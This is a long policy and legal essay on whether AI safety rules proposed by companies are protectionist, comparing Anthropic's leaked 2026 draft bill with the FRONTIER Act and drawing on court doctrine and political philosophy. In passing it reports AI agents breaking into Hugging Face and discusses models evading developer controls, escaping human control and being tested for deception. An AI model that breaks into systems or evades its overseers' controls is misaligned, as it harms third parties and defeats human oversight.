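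In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's restrictions on opticians without asking whether they improved anyone's eyesight. The Court said it was enough that "it might be thought" that the law was a rational way to correct some evil. The justices suggested reasons the legislature *might* have had, such as encouraging eye examinations that could detect disease. They said people who disliked the law should turn to the polls, not the courts.

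The *Kassel* plurality gave a reason for judges to defer more when a safety rule burdens local businesses: those businesses can complain to their own legislators, so ordinary politics limits the rule. Outsiders have much less influence. The explanation is imperfect, because opticians may be too few to outvote a larger profession, and the company in *Lee Optical* was itself owned by an outsider, a Texas firm.

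Under such a lenient test, a law's survival in court is weak evidence that it is a good law. A dispute over casket sales in Oklahoma shows how little a state may have to prove. The state allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets within its borders, officially to protect consumers. A license required two years of college courses, a degree in mortuary science and a year's apprenticeship that included embalming at least 25 bodies, according to Reason's *Coffin Break* (2005).

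A company that sold caskets online sued, but the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). The court held that protecting one local industry from competition was in itself a legitimate state interest (FindLaw, *Powers v. Harris*, 2004). It did not find that the training protected consumers. Judge Timothy Tymkovich also voted to uphold the law but rejected this reasoning. He wrote that no precedent allowed a state to act on the "bare preference of one economic actor" without some wider public benefit, according to *Federal Appeals Court Approves Naked Economic Protectionism*, a page by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers had represented the casket sellers.

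Agarwal and Ellig noted in *Buried Online* that federal courts had already disagreed about such laws. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for Benedictine monks in Louisiana who wanted to sell the plain wooden caskets they made. Louisiana claimed that allowing only funeral directors to sell caskets protected consumers and public health. But the state did not require a casket for burial, set no standards for building one, and let residents make their own or order one from another state. The judges concluded that the restriction had no rational connection to either purpose, and that protecting a favored industry was not a legitimate purpose on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the disagreement between the two appeals courts remained.

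The two courts disagreed about laws that only serve one group's preference. Even under the stricter Louisiana decision, a law that protects the public is not invalid just because an established industry also wants it. A critic who shows only that Anthropic favors a rule would therefore lose in either court.

### Applying the tests to AI

Four tests recur in these cases, although no court applied all of them in the same way:

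| Test | Where it mattered | Question about an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of risk | Beef hormones, Iowa's trucks | Does the evidence concern the models and dangers that the rule covers? |
| A less restrictive alternative | Liqueur, beer | Would disclosure or a narrower duty protect people as well? |
| Consistency | Beer, beef hormones | Does the rule exempt models that are just as dangerous? |
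| Equal burden | Iowa's trucks | Do local or favored firms escape the cost? |

These tests don't depend on whether a rule matches somebody's existing practice. A match can lead a court to examine the rule more closely, as when Germany used its own brewers' recipe to judge what other brewers needed, but to reject the rule the court still has to find a fault in the rule itself.

The beef case suggests that the evidence should be about the specific risk. Evidence that AI can be dangerous is general in the same way as the studies showing that hormones can cause cancer. A government that wanted to block a model's release because of its hacking ability would have a stronger case if it showed what that model, or a similar one, could do with its safeguards in place. That kind of evidence was in dispute when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

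Judges have often preferred a label to a ban, and disclosure laws such as SB 53 look like the AI equivalent of a label. A label lets someone buying a weak liqueur decide whether to accept any risk, but the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would probably never have used the model or read its safety report. Disclosure protects third parties only if a regulator, an insurer or a customer acts on what the developer discloses. A stricter rule may therefore be necessary for some AI risks, even though a label was enough for liqueur.

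Consistency is an awkward test for laws that exempt smaller companies, because those companies may also build dangerous models. Sparing them a cost they can't afford is a reason for the exemption, but it is unrelated to risk. The Appellate Body's approach seems right here, since an inconsistency is a reason to investigate a rule but may have an innocent explanation.

Applying the same rule to everyone is also not enough. Germany's minimum alcohol content applied to every liqueur, but in practice it kept out foreign products that had always been weaker. A law requiring every AI developer to use one company's testing method would likewise apply to all of them but cost some more than others.

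### What judges cannot easily know

Powell and Rehnquist read the same evidence about trucks and reached opposite conclusions. Judges will probably find AI harder, because they would have to decide whether a test result reveals a dangerous ability and whether a safeguard will withstand determined attackers. The Appellate Body said that WTO panels are "poorly suited" to redoing a government's scientific work, but it also refused to accept whatever the government concluded. According to the European side's account, as reported by the WTO (2008), the Appellate Body told panels in a later ruling in the same dispute to ask whether a risk assessment rests on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence, rather than decide which science is best. Judges can often answer this narrower question with help from experts, though they could still uphold a well-argued assessment that turned out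 to be wrong.

Harms that have never happened are a more serious difficulty. Consolidated could compare accident rates because its trucks had driven more than 100 million miles. Even so, with one death for each type of truck, the figures could not show which was more likely to kill someone. Nobody has any comparable record for AI catastrophes. A few quiet years would prove little, because if there were a 10% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 59% chance of getting through five years without one:

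0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A court that demanded accident statistics would reject a rule against a very large risk as readily as a rule against an imaginary one.

The beef ruling was more flexible than this. The Appellate Body held that a government need not show that a risk exceeds some minimum size, and may rely on a minority of qualified scientists, especially when the risk is life-threatening. Its evidence need not come from a laboratory, because what matters is the risk in "the real world where people live and work and die". The Appellate Body also said that governments commonly act with precaution when harm to health would be irreversible, but that they still need a risk assessment. For AI, an assessment could draw on tests of what models can do, smaller incidents, and a reasoned account of how these could lead to a disaster.

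WTO food-safety rules also let a government adopt a provisional measure when evidence is insufficient, as long as it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Europeans chose not to rely on this provision in the beef case. The provision would be a sensible model for AI rules about unprecedented harms, much like the sunset clauses and data collection that Kevin Frazier recommended. But a later review would not help with an irreversible decision, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

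### State AI safety laws in court

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act under any of these doctrines, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. The WTO rules in the beef case cover only food safety and animal and plant health, and the European cases concern trade between EU countries, so any challenge would have to rely on American law. A December 2025 executive order from the Trump administration set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

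A company that argued only that SB 53 was unreasonable would almost certainly lose under *Lee Optical*, because a legislature could rationally think that making developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents would help prevent disasters. The law would probably also survive under the Louisiana casket decision, since its duties are obviously connected to its stated purpose.

A challenge based on interstate commerce would be more serious, but it has become harder to win since *Kassel*. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Three of the justices thought that courts could not weigh a moral benefit against an economic cost. The claimed benefit of SB 53 is safety, to which judges have traditionally deferred, and the law applies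 to California companies and outsiders alike. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so they can lobby the legislators who regulate them.

New York's law falls more heavily on outsiders. But its duties largely match California's, whereas Iowa's limit forced trucks to change or turn back at the border. Neither New York nor California has anything like Iowa's exemption for its border cities. A state would be much more likely to lose if it required every developer to use a local company's tests, exempted that company's existing models, and could not show that the tests detected anything other tests missed.

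## What did the objection add to the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 draft bill?

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill, so critics could test their suspicions on a bill the company had written itself. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

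Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each frontier lab and its models. A lab could pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that Commerce would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, rather than block the model on its own authority. No other department, agency or office could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.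 It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Most of the critics wanted a stricter law. Brian Merchant's complaint, by contrast, was that a company had written the bill at all.

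### The draft and the FRONTIER Act

The critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him.

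Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill would have an under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license the organizations that verify them. The very largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessments. The under secretary could also adjust the bill's compute threshold as technology changed. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model in an emergency if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

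| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the labs? | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | Verifiers whom Commerce licenses and oversees |
| Who can block a model? | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| How much harm must a model threaten? | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same amounts |
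| Which state rules give way? | Rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
| Can officials update the standards? | No, only Congress can | Yes |

The threshold attracted a lot of scorn. TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics called it autocratic to let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so they are no reason to prefer it to Anthropic's draft. The technology adviser Neely also pointed out, in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), that a threshold for blocking a model doesn't imply that smaller harms are acceptable. Victims of a smaller accident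 could still sue.

A developer that must retain a verifier will presumably pay for it under the FRONTIER Act too, so payment by the labs is not much of a difference either. The important difference is that the Act would require the verifier to have a license, which it could lose.

### What the critics found in the clauses

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), published by Transformer, contains the fullest comparison of the two bills. Hashim pointed out that the draft set no standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would therefore compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

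The rule that payment must not depend on the results would not prevent this, because a lab could pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one next time. Licensing would not remove the temptation, but an evaluator that kept missing obvious dangers would risk losing its license, and with it all its clients.

The draft also makes it hard for Commerce to win in court. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had said, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The WTO's Appellate Body prescribed a more deferential review in the beef dispute.

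The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge is unlikely to overlook that harm, since Commerce's whole case would be about it. But if the law lists only the harms of blocking, the developer's lawyers could argue that those harms should count for more. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence.

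Calvin claimed more broadly that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. This is more serious than saying the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because a bill can be weaker than its rival and still improve on having no federal law. He based the claim on the preemption clause, which would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. He seems to be right as far as the states are concerned.

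Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, objected that the draft would displace many state safety laws without creating a federal regime that could evolve. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. This omission is odd because Anthropic had asked California to let regulators update SB 53's rules. One remedy would be to put an expiry date on the preemption. The June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

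Hashim also found clauses in which Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act. It had good provisions on companies' security, and it dealt with containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, had already wanted in August to add containment language to the Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hashim thought the draft's improvements did not make up for the rest of it.

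### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics that weekend. He said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to become law. The company was still working out whether and how to turn newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, into legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement and replied to it point by point (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

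On preemption, Cimino said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He compared this to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The draft preserved state whistleblower laws and state common law on liability, and he said that any ambiguity favored the states. But he also said that the language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

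Cimino said preemption was included because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation. Obernolte's long search for a Democratic partner suggests that this is true. That reluctance explains why a bill might need a preemption clause, but not why Anthropic's clause went further than Obernolte's. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition.

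Cimino said that the power to block a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He agreed that the standard could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He based his approach on the law on urgent workplace and chemical hazards, which lets courts act quickly.

Mowshowitz thought the comparison failed because a workplace accident does limited damage, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under the workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He pointed out that the government had already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that he thought had damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology. He wanted a formal power that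 a company could quickly challenge in court.

How much a delay matters depends on how the company releases the model. A judge can still stop a model next week if the company runs it on its own servers, though some users may do harm in the meantime. But an order is useless if it comes a day after the company publishes the weights. A temporary order that takes effect at once and lapses unless a judge confirms it within days would answer Mowshowitz's concern and most of Cimino's.

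Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This seems to conflict with the clause that stops every other department, agency and office from suspending a model. Export controls may survive because Commerce itself administers them, but it is less clear what would happen to powers held by, say, the Defense Department. If export controls do survive, the draft would not have stopped the Fable 5 shutdown, the kind of abrupt, unexplained action that Anthropic most wanted to prevent.

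Cimino said the draft had taken its thresholds directly from California law. The figures match those in SB 53, but that law uses them to determine which risks a developer must plan for and report on, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may step in. A high figure in the draft therefore limits intervention, which is the opposite of what a cautious legislator would want. The draft's list of causes is also shorter than California's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

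Cimino said it was probably time to re-examine the thresholds. Mowshowitz agreed that they had always been a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thought that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had changed the balance. Such an incident could easily cause less than $1 billion in damage and injure nobody.

### From the leak to December

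In November, Amodei published principles for legislation that went well beyond the draft. Besides risk assessments, testing and audits, he called for evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace development across the whole frontier. He presented them as an early outline, not a new bill.

On December 7 Amodei acknowledged mistakes in how the company produced the October draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, that the draft's preemption language was too broad, and that he had not read the draft himself. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would personally join its lobbying in Congress and the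 states over the coming months. The company does not appear to have published a revised draft by December 7.

This account makes it less likely that Amodei personally planned the weak clauses. But it somewhat strengthens the objection to companies writing laws, because Anthropic's spokesperson endorsed the text in October when Amodei, its chief executive, had not read it. The draft was also weaker than what he had publicly asked for. Axios reported that he wrote in June that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet "high standards of safety". Under the draft, Commerce could not set such standards, and a model that did badly in an evaluation would stay on the market unless a judge found that a catastrophe was imminent.

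The FRONTIER Act's prospects were uncertain too. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. That month, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought only a different bill had a chance before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing that other bill.

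### One description for opposite proposals

Before the leak, critics who accused Anthropic of serving itself usually meant that strict rules would help the company, as Karpf did in September. In October, Hashim objected that the draft's rules were too lax, and wrote that it read like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. In November, when Amodei again asked for strict rules, *National Review* complained that these too were his own.

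These different critics could all be right about Anthropic's motives, because a company can profit from a strict rule on one subject and a lax rule on another. But a lawmaker who knew only that each proposal was Anthropic's way of doing things could not have told the strict ones from the lax one, or judged which would protect the public better.

The criticisms of particular clauses did help in judging the bill. If a senator with no ties to the industry had written the same draft, Bullock's prediction about cheap audits, Calvin's point about the one-sided instruction to the judge and Purser's point about standards that nobody could update would all be just as plausible. Merchant's objection would no longer apply, even though the bill would be no safer.

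The draft also doesn't fit well with the claim that Anthropic wants everyone to copy its practices. By October Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Its draft would have required competitors only to undergo periodic evaluations by people who could certify themselves. Anthropic may have wanted this text to become law, but a competitor could have complied while doing much less than Anthropic does.

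Knowing who wrote a bill can still help readers decide where to look for faults. Neely gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warned that a regulated company tends to propose standards it can meet. He expected the important choices to be in the definitions, the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may go to court. Critics found several faults in these places, where readers who trusted Anthropic might have looked less carefully. The suspicion was useful because it led people to read the clauses, and the faults they found would count against the bill whoever wrote it.

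### Does the draft favor Anthropic over its rivals?

Someone who distrusts Anthropic can reply that "Anthropic's way" was never meant to be the whole argument. A self-interested company would be expected to write rules that are light on itself and heavy on its rivals. To check whether Anthropic did this, one can compare its draft clause by clause with the FRONTIER Act, a convenient baseline because members of both parties sponsored it.

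| Clause in the draft | Lighter on Anthropic than the FRONTIER Act? | Heavier on rivals than on Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators without licenses | Yes | No: careless labs gain most from lenient evaluators |
| Court order needed to block a model | Yes | No: it protects every lab |
| $1 billion or 50 people | About the same | No |
| Preemption of state power to suspend models | Yes | No: every lab benefits |
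| No power to update standards | Probably | Unclear: fixed rules suit whoever already complies |
| Security, containment and automated research | No, stricter | Possibly, if Anthropic already meets them |

The first half of the prediction largely holds, since four of the six clauses are probably lighter on Anthropic than the FRONTIER Act would be, and only one is stricter. The second half largely fails, because the lighter clauses would mostly help Anthropic's competitors too. A lab that had never let outsiders examine its models would benefit more from lenient evaluations than Anthropic, which has already arranged for outside scrutiny. This looks more like a company seeking lighter rules for its whole industry than one trying to shut out rivals. Most of the policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had feared such industry-wide loosening.

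The check has a gap concerning small competitors. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for the very largest developers. If Anthropic's draft extended evaluations to much smaller companies, it could burden them more than the FRONTIER Act would, even if evaluators were cheap. The public argument hardly touched on this. Cimino listed four main criticisms (preemption, blocking, thresholds and updates), and none of them was that the draft would hurt rivals. But the loudest critics were safety advocates looking for weaknesses, whereas a small developer might have looked for costs. According to EconoTimes, some social media users did ask whether Anthropic's regulatory strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors, but their concern was with the strategy as a whole.

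The result also depends on what the draft is compared with. Compared with the law as it stood in October, the draft would add a burden, because SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have had no reason to propose such a requirement, though it might have accepted one to escape stricter state laws, which Hashim thought were imminent.

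Hashim argued that Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it, a simpler explanation than commercial advantage. Mowshowitz similarly thought the company worried more about the government's power over Anthropic than about its lack of power over everyone. This explanation fits the blocking clauses well, given what had happened to Fable 5. The motive is partly selfish, but it is also partly a reasonable fear, because any lab could be targeted next.

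Fear of abuse explains some clauses better than others. It is a good reason to involve a judge, but a poor reason to tell the judge to weigh only the harms of a blocking order. It might explain why Anthropic did not want officials to choose the evaluators, since an administration could license its friends. It does not explain leaving evaluators without any standards, which Congress could have written into the bill. That clause would save every lab money without protecting any of them from political favoritism, so it is the best evidence in the draft that commercial interest affected the text. But it could also be the work of a team that, by Amodei's account, was writing more than anyone had asked it to.

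Anthropic's revisions should provide better evidence. Cimino promised to let states set standards for evaluators, which would partly fix the weakest clause. Lawmakers could also offer Anthropic two amendments. One would add federal standards for evaluators, and the other would let Commerce halt a model for a few days while a judge considers the case. A company worried mainly about abuse could accept both if the judge's review was prompt and the standards were public. If Anthropic resisted the first, it would be much harder to believe that it had left the standards out by mistake.

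## Whose safety standards may bind everyone else?

Even if Anthropic is sincere, its proposed rule burdens rivals no more than it burdens Anthropic, and the rule works, a critic can still ask why one view of acceptable danger should bind everyone when people disagree about it. Better evidence would not settle the question. Suppose everyone agrees that testing frontier models before release would delay each one by 30 days and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A cancer patient waiting for an AI-designed drug might oppose the delay, while a healthy parent of young children might support it. Whether or not the law requires testing, one of them will have to live with the other's choice.

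Three political philosophers suggest different ways to justify binding both of them. John Rawls looked at the reasons for a law, Jeremy Waldron at the procedure that produced it, and Friedrich Hayek at what its makers could know. Their arguments can be applied to a law that requires every developer to submit its frontier models for outside testing and blocks any model that fails.

### Reasons that others could accept

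In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about religion, morality and how to live, because the evidence is complex, their experiences differ, and they weigh the same considerations differently. Because the state forces people to obey its laws, he thought citizens should justify the most basic ones with reasons that people of other outlooks could reasonably accept. A law that closed shops on Sundays because God commanded rest would fail this standard, while one meant to give workers a common day off might pass.

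Mandatory testing can pass too, depending on the argument for it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis writes that humanity is in "the foothills of the singularity". Many citizens find this absurd, so supporters of a law could not expect them to accept it as a justification. But Hassabis also notes that frontier models already create problems for cybersecurity, and people can accept that reason whatever they think about the singularity.

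Rawls allowed public arguments to draw on science only where it is uncontroversial. If a model breaks into a test network, anyone with the training can inspect the logs. But experts dispute whether a future model will escape human control, and Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Rawls's standard therefore supports blocking a model for a demonstrated ability more readily than because of a forecast.

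Applied strictly, Rawls's standard would stop governments from acting on any danger that scientists still dispute, which seems to give too much weight to avoiding coercion over preventing harm. A supporter of testing could reply that people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can all see a reason to check. That justifies a test but not any particular pass mark. Rawls also meant his standard mainly for constitutional questions and basic justice, and a testing law may involve neither.

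On this view, it makes no difference who proposed the law. Anthropic's rivals could be expected to accept "this test catches models that can attack hospitals" as a reason for it, even if Anthropic gives that reason, but not "Anthropic already does this."

### A fair vote

Waldron thinks people disagree about justice as deeply as they disagree about religion, so a philosopher's standard for acceptable reasons will be disputed too. But people still need a common policy on some matters. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that a vote in a representative assembly then gives law its authority, because everyone's views count equally and the losers don't have to pretend they were wrong. On this view, the cancer patient must obey the testing law even if she was right to oppose it, but she can campaign to repeal it.

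The most direct answer to the restatement objection draws on Waldron's argument that a statute from a large assembly does not express one person's intentions, because members with different aims vote on a text that many people have altered. New York's RAISE Act, which ended up weaker than its sponsors wanted, is an example. Even if a company's lobbyist wrote the first draft of a bill, it is the elected legislators' law once they have debated, amended and passed it.

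Who proposes a rule can still affect what legislators think about. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. It found that OpenAI specified how federal law would preempt state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds, or which institutions would assess models. Policymakers would have to work out much of that themselves.

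A company can also influence which harms lawmakers consider. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a new body to regulate frontier models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, but would leave chatbots and other everyday AI mostly to existing law. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects that this division treats dramatic dangers as urgent and makes slower ones easy to overlook, such as software that ranks job applicants or chatbots that take readers away from local newspapers. Legislators could accept the division without questioning it, even if they amended everything else in Google's plan.

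Amendment alone is therefore weak evidence that a legislature has made a company's proposal its own. The evidence is stronger if the legislators also had a serious alternative to consider and advisers who did not work for the company. California had both when it passed SB 53, because it had already debated the stricter SB 1047 and had a report from the governor's working group. Under those conditions, who sponsored the law no longer affects whether it may bind people.

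Waldron's argument also depends on the assembly, so it gives much less support to rules that officials or a private board write later under a vague mandate, and none to the claim that people abroad, who had no vote, must accept them.

### Room for experiment

Hayek doubted that any central body could know enough to plan well. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular times and places. A hospital's staff know how a month's delay would harm its patients, and a developer's engineers know which of their safeguards tend to fail. Hayek thought societies learn more when people can try different things under general rules.

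Hayek did not oppose all regulation, though people often cite him as if he did. In the same essay he granted that well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command *scientific* knowledge, though he added that somebody would have to choose them. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted laws that ban certain poisons or require precautions in their use, as long as the benefits exceed the social costs. Whether a model can help design a pathogen is mostly a scientific question, so Hayek's argument applies more to how to test models than to whether to test them.

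There is a good case for letting AI developers choose their own safety methods. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared five American proposals and found no consensus about which techniques best reduce AI's risks. A statute that required one technique would make it harder to discover a better one. Hayek's reasoning supports a law that specifies the dangers, lets developers choose their safeguards, and accepts results from more than one tester.

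People can learn from an experiment only if they survive it, and the experiment is fair only if others can opt out. A developer who publishes the weights of a model that can help make a pandemic virus exposes everyone to the risk, and nobody can opt out. Competition between testers can also go wrong when labs choose and pay them, as Charlie Bullock warned about the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill.

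Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, shares some of Hayek's concern. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) warns that lawmakers tend to "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". He still thinks rules are necessary, because without them companies can act unilaterally in their own interest.

Hayek would slightly favor a rule that began as a company's practice, because someone has already tried it. But Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators only in September 2026, so the trial has been short, and a law that made every lab do the same would leave no labs without the rule for comparison.

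### Who sets the standard, who pays and who can change it

Even a legislature that has properly debated mandatory testing must leave many decisions to someone else, because tests go out of date within months. The main designs differ in who makes those decisions:

| Design | Who sets the standard? | Who pays? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Officials, within limits set by Congress | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency, Congress and, in practice, the president |
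| Supervised industry body | A board of industry and outside members | The companies it regulates | The board, subject to a federal agency |
| Independent standard-setter | Full-time experts without industry ties | A foundation or other source that the experts do not control | The experts, though governments decide whether to require the standard |
| Competing state laws | Each legislature, which may leave details to developers | State taxpayers, or developers through fees | Each legislature, unless Congress preempts it |

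In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and industry would provide most of its funding. The body would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and test those models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. It would consult the labs on its tests at first, but eventually keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

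Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests had met that standard. Models behind the frontier, including those of most startups, would be exempt.

People who agree on little else supported the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, that Elon Musk and Sam Altman both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks preferred it to direct regulation by government. Amodei supported it too, although he himself proposed a federal agency that could block a model from the first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Sacks's approval is surprising, given his complaints about regulatory capture. A body funded by all the large labs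 is less likely than a single company to favor one of them, but it may favor all of them over the public.

FINRA's record gives some reason to worry. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, cited by Kahn, found that it labeled none in the first year, when SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it is not neutral. But Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has also said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

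Industry does not have a majority on FINRA's board. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members: the chief executive, 10 industry members, and 11 to 14 public members. Neither Hassabis nor Google proposed a number of industry seats. Google's proposal, published a month before his, would mix independent directors with industry representatives and balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Its auditors would send their final reports confidentially to the regulatory body after companies had a chance to fix any problems.

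Wheeler objects that self-regulation leaves too much to the companies. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), he and Blair Levin called for uniform, enforceable safety standards, arguing that without them some firms will cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) argued again that labs' decisions must serve the public interest. In October, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that an accord announced by the president let AI companies define the scope of their own oversight.

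How far Wheeler's criticism applies to Hassabis's plan depends on whether participation is voluntary or mandatory. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026) quotes Mark Thomas, who had made a similar proposal in *Lawfare*, as saying that statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight separate a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation. While participation is voluntary, Hassabis's body would lack at least mandatory membership, and the criticism would largely apply. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a clear timetable for making the system mandatory, and for independent audits. A mandatory version would meet the demand for enforceable, uniform standards, but the companies would still pay the organization that wrote them.

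Steele (2026) writes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory bodies could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. The White House seemed to be moving the other way. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, that the remaining choices were a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. A draft executive order for a self-regulatory body later stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

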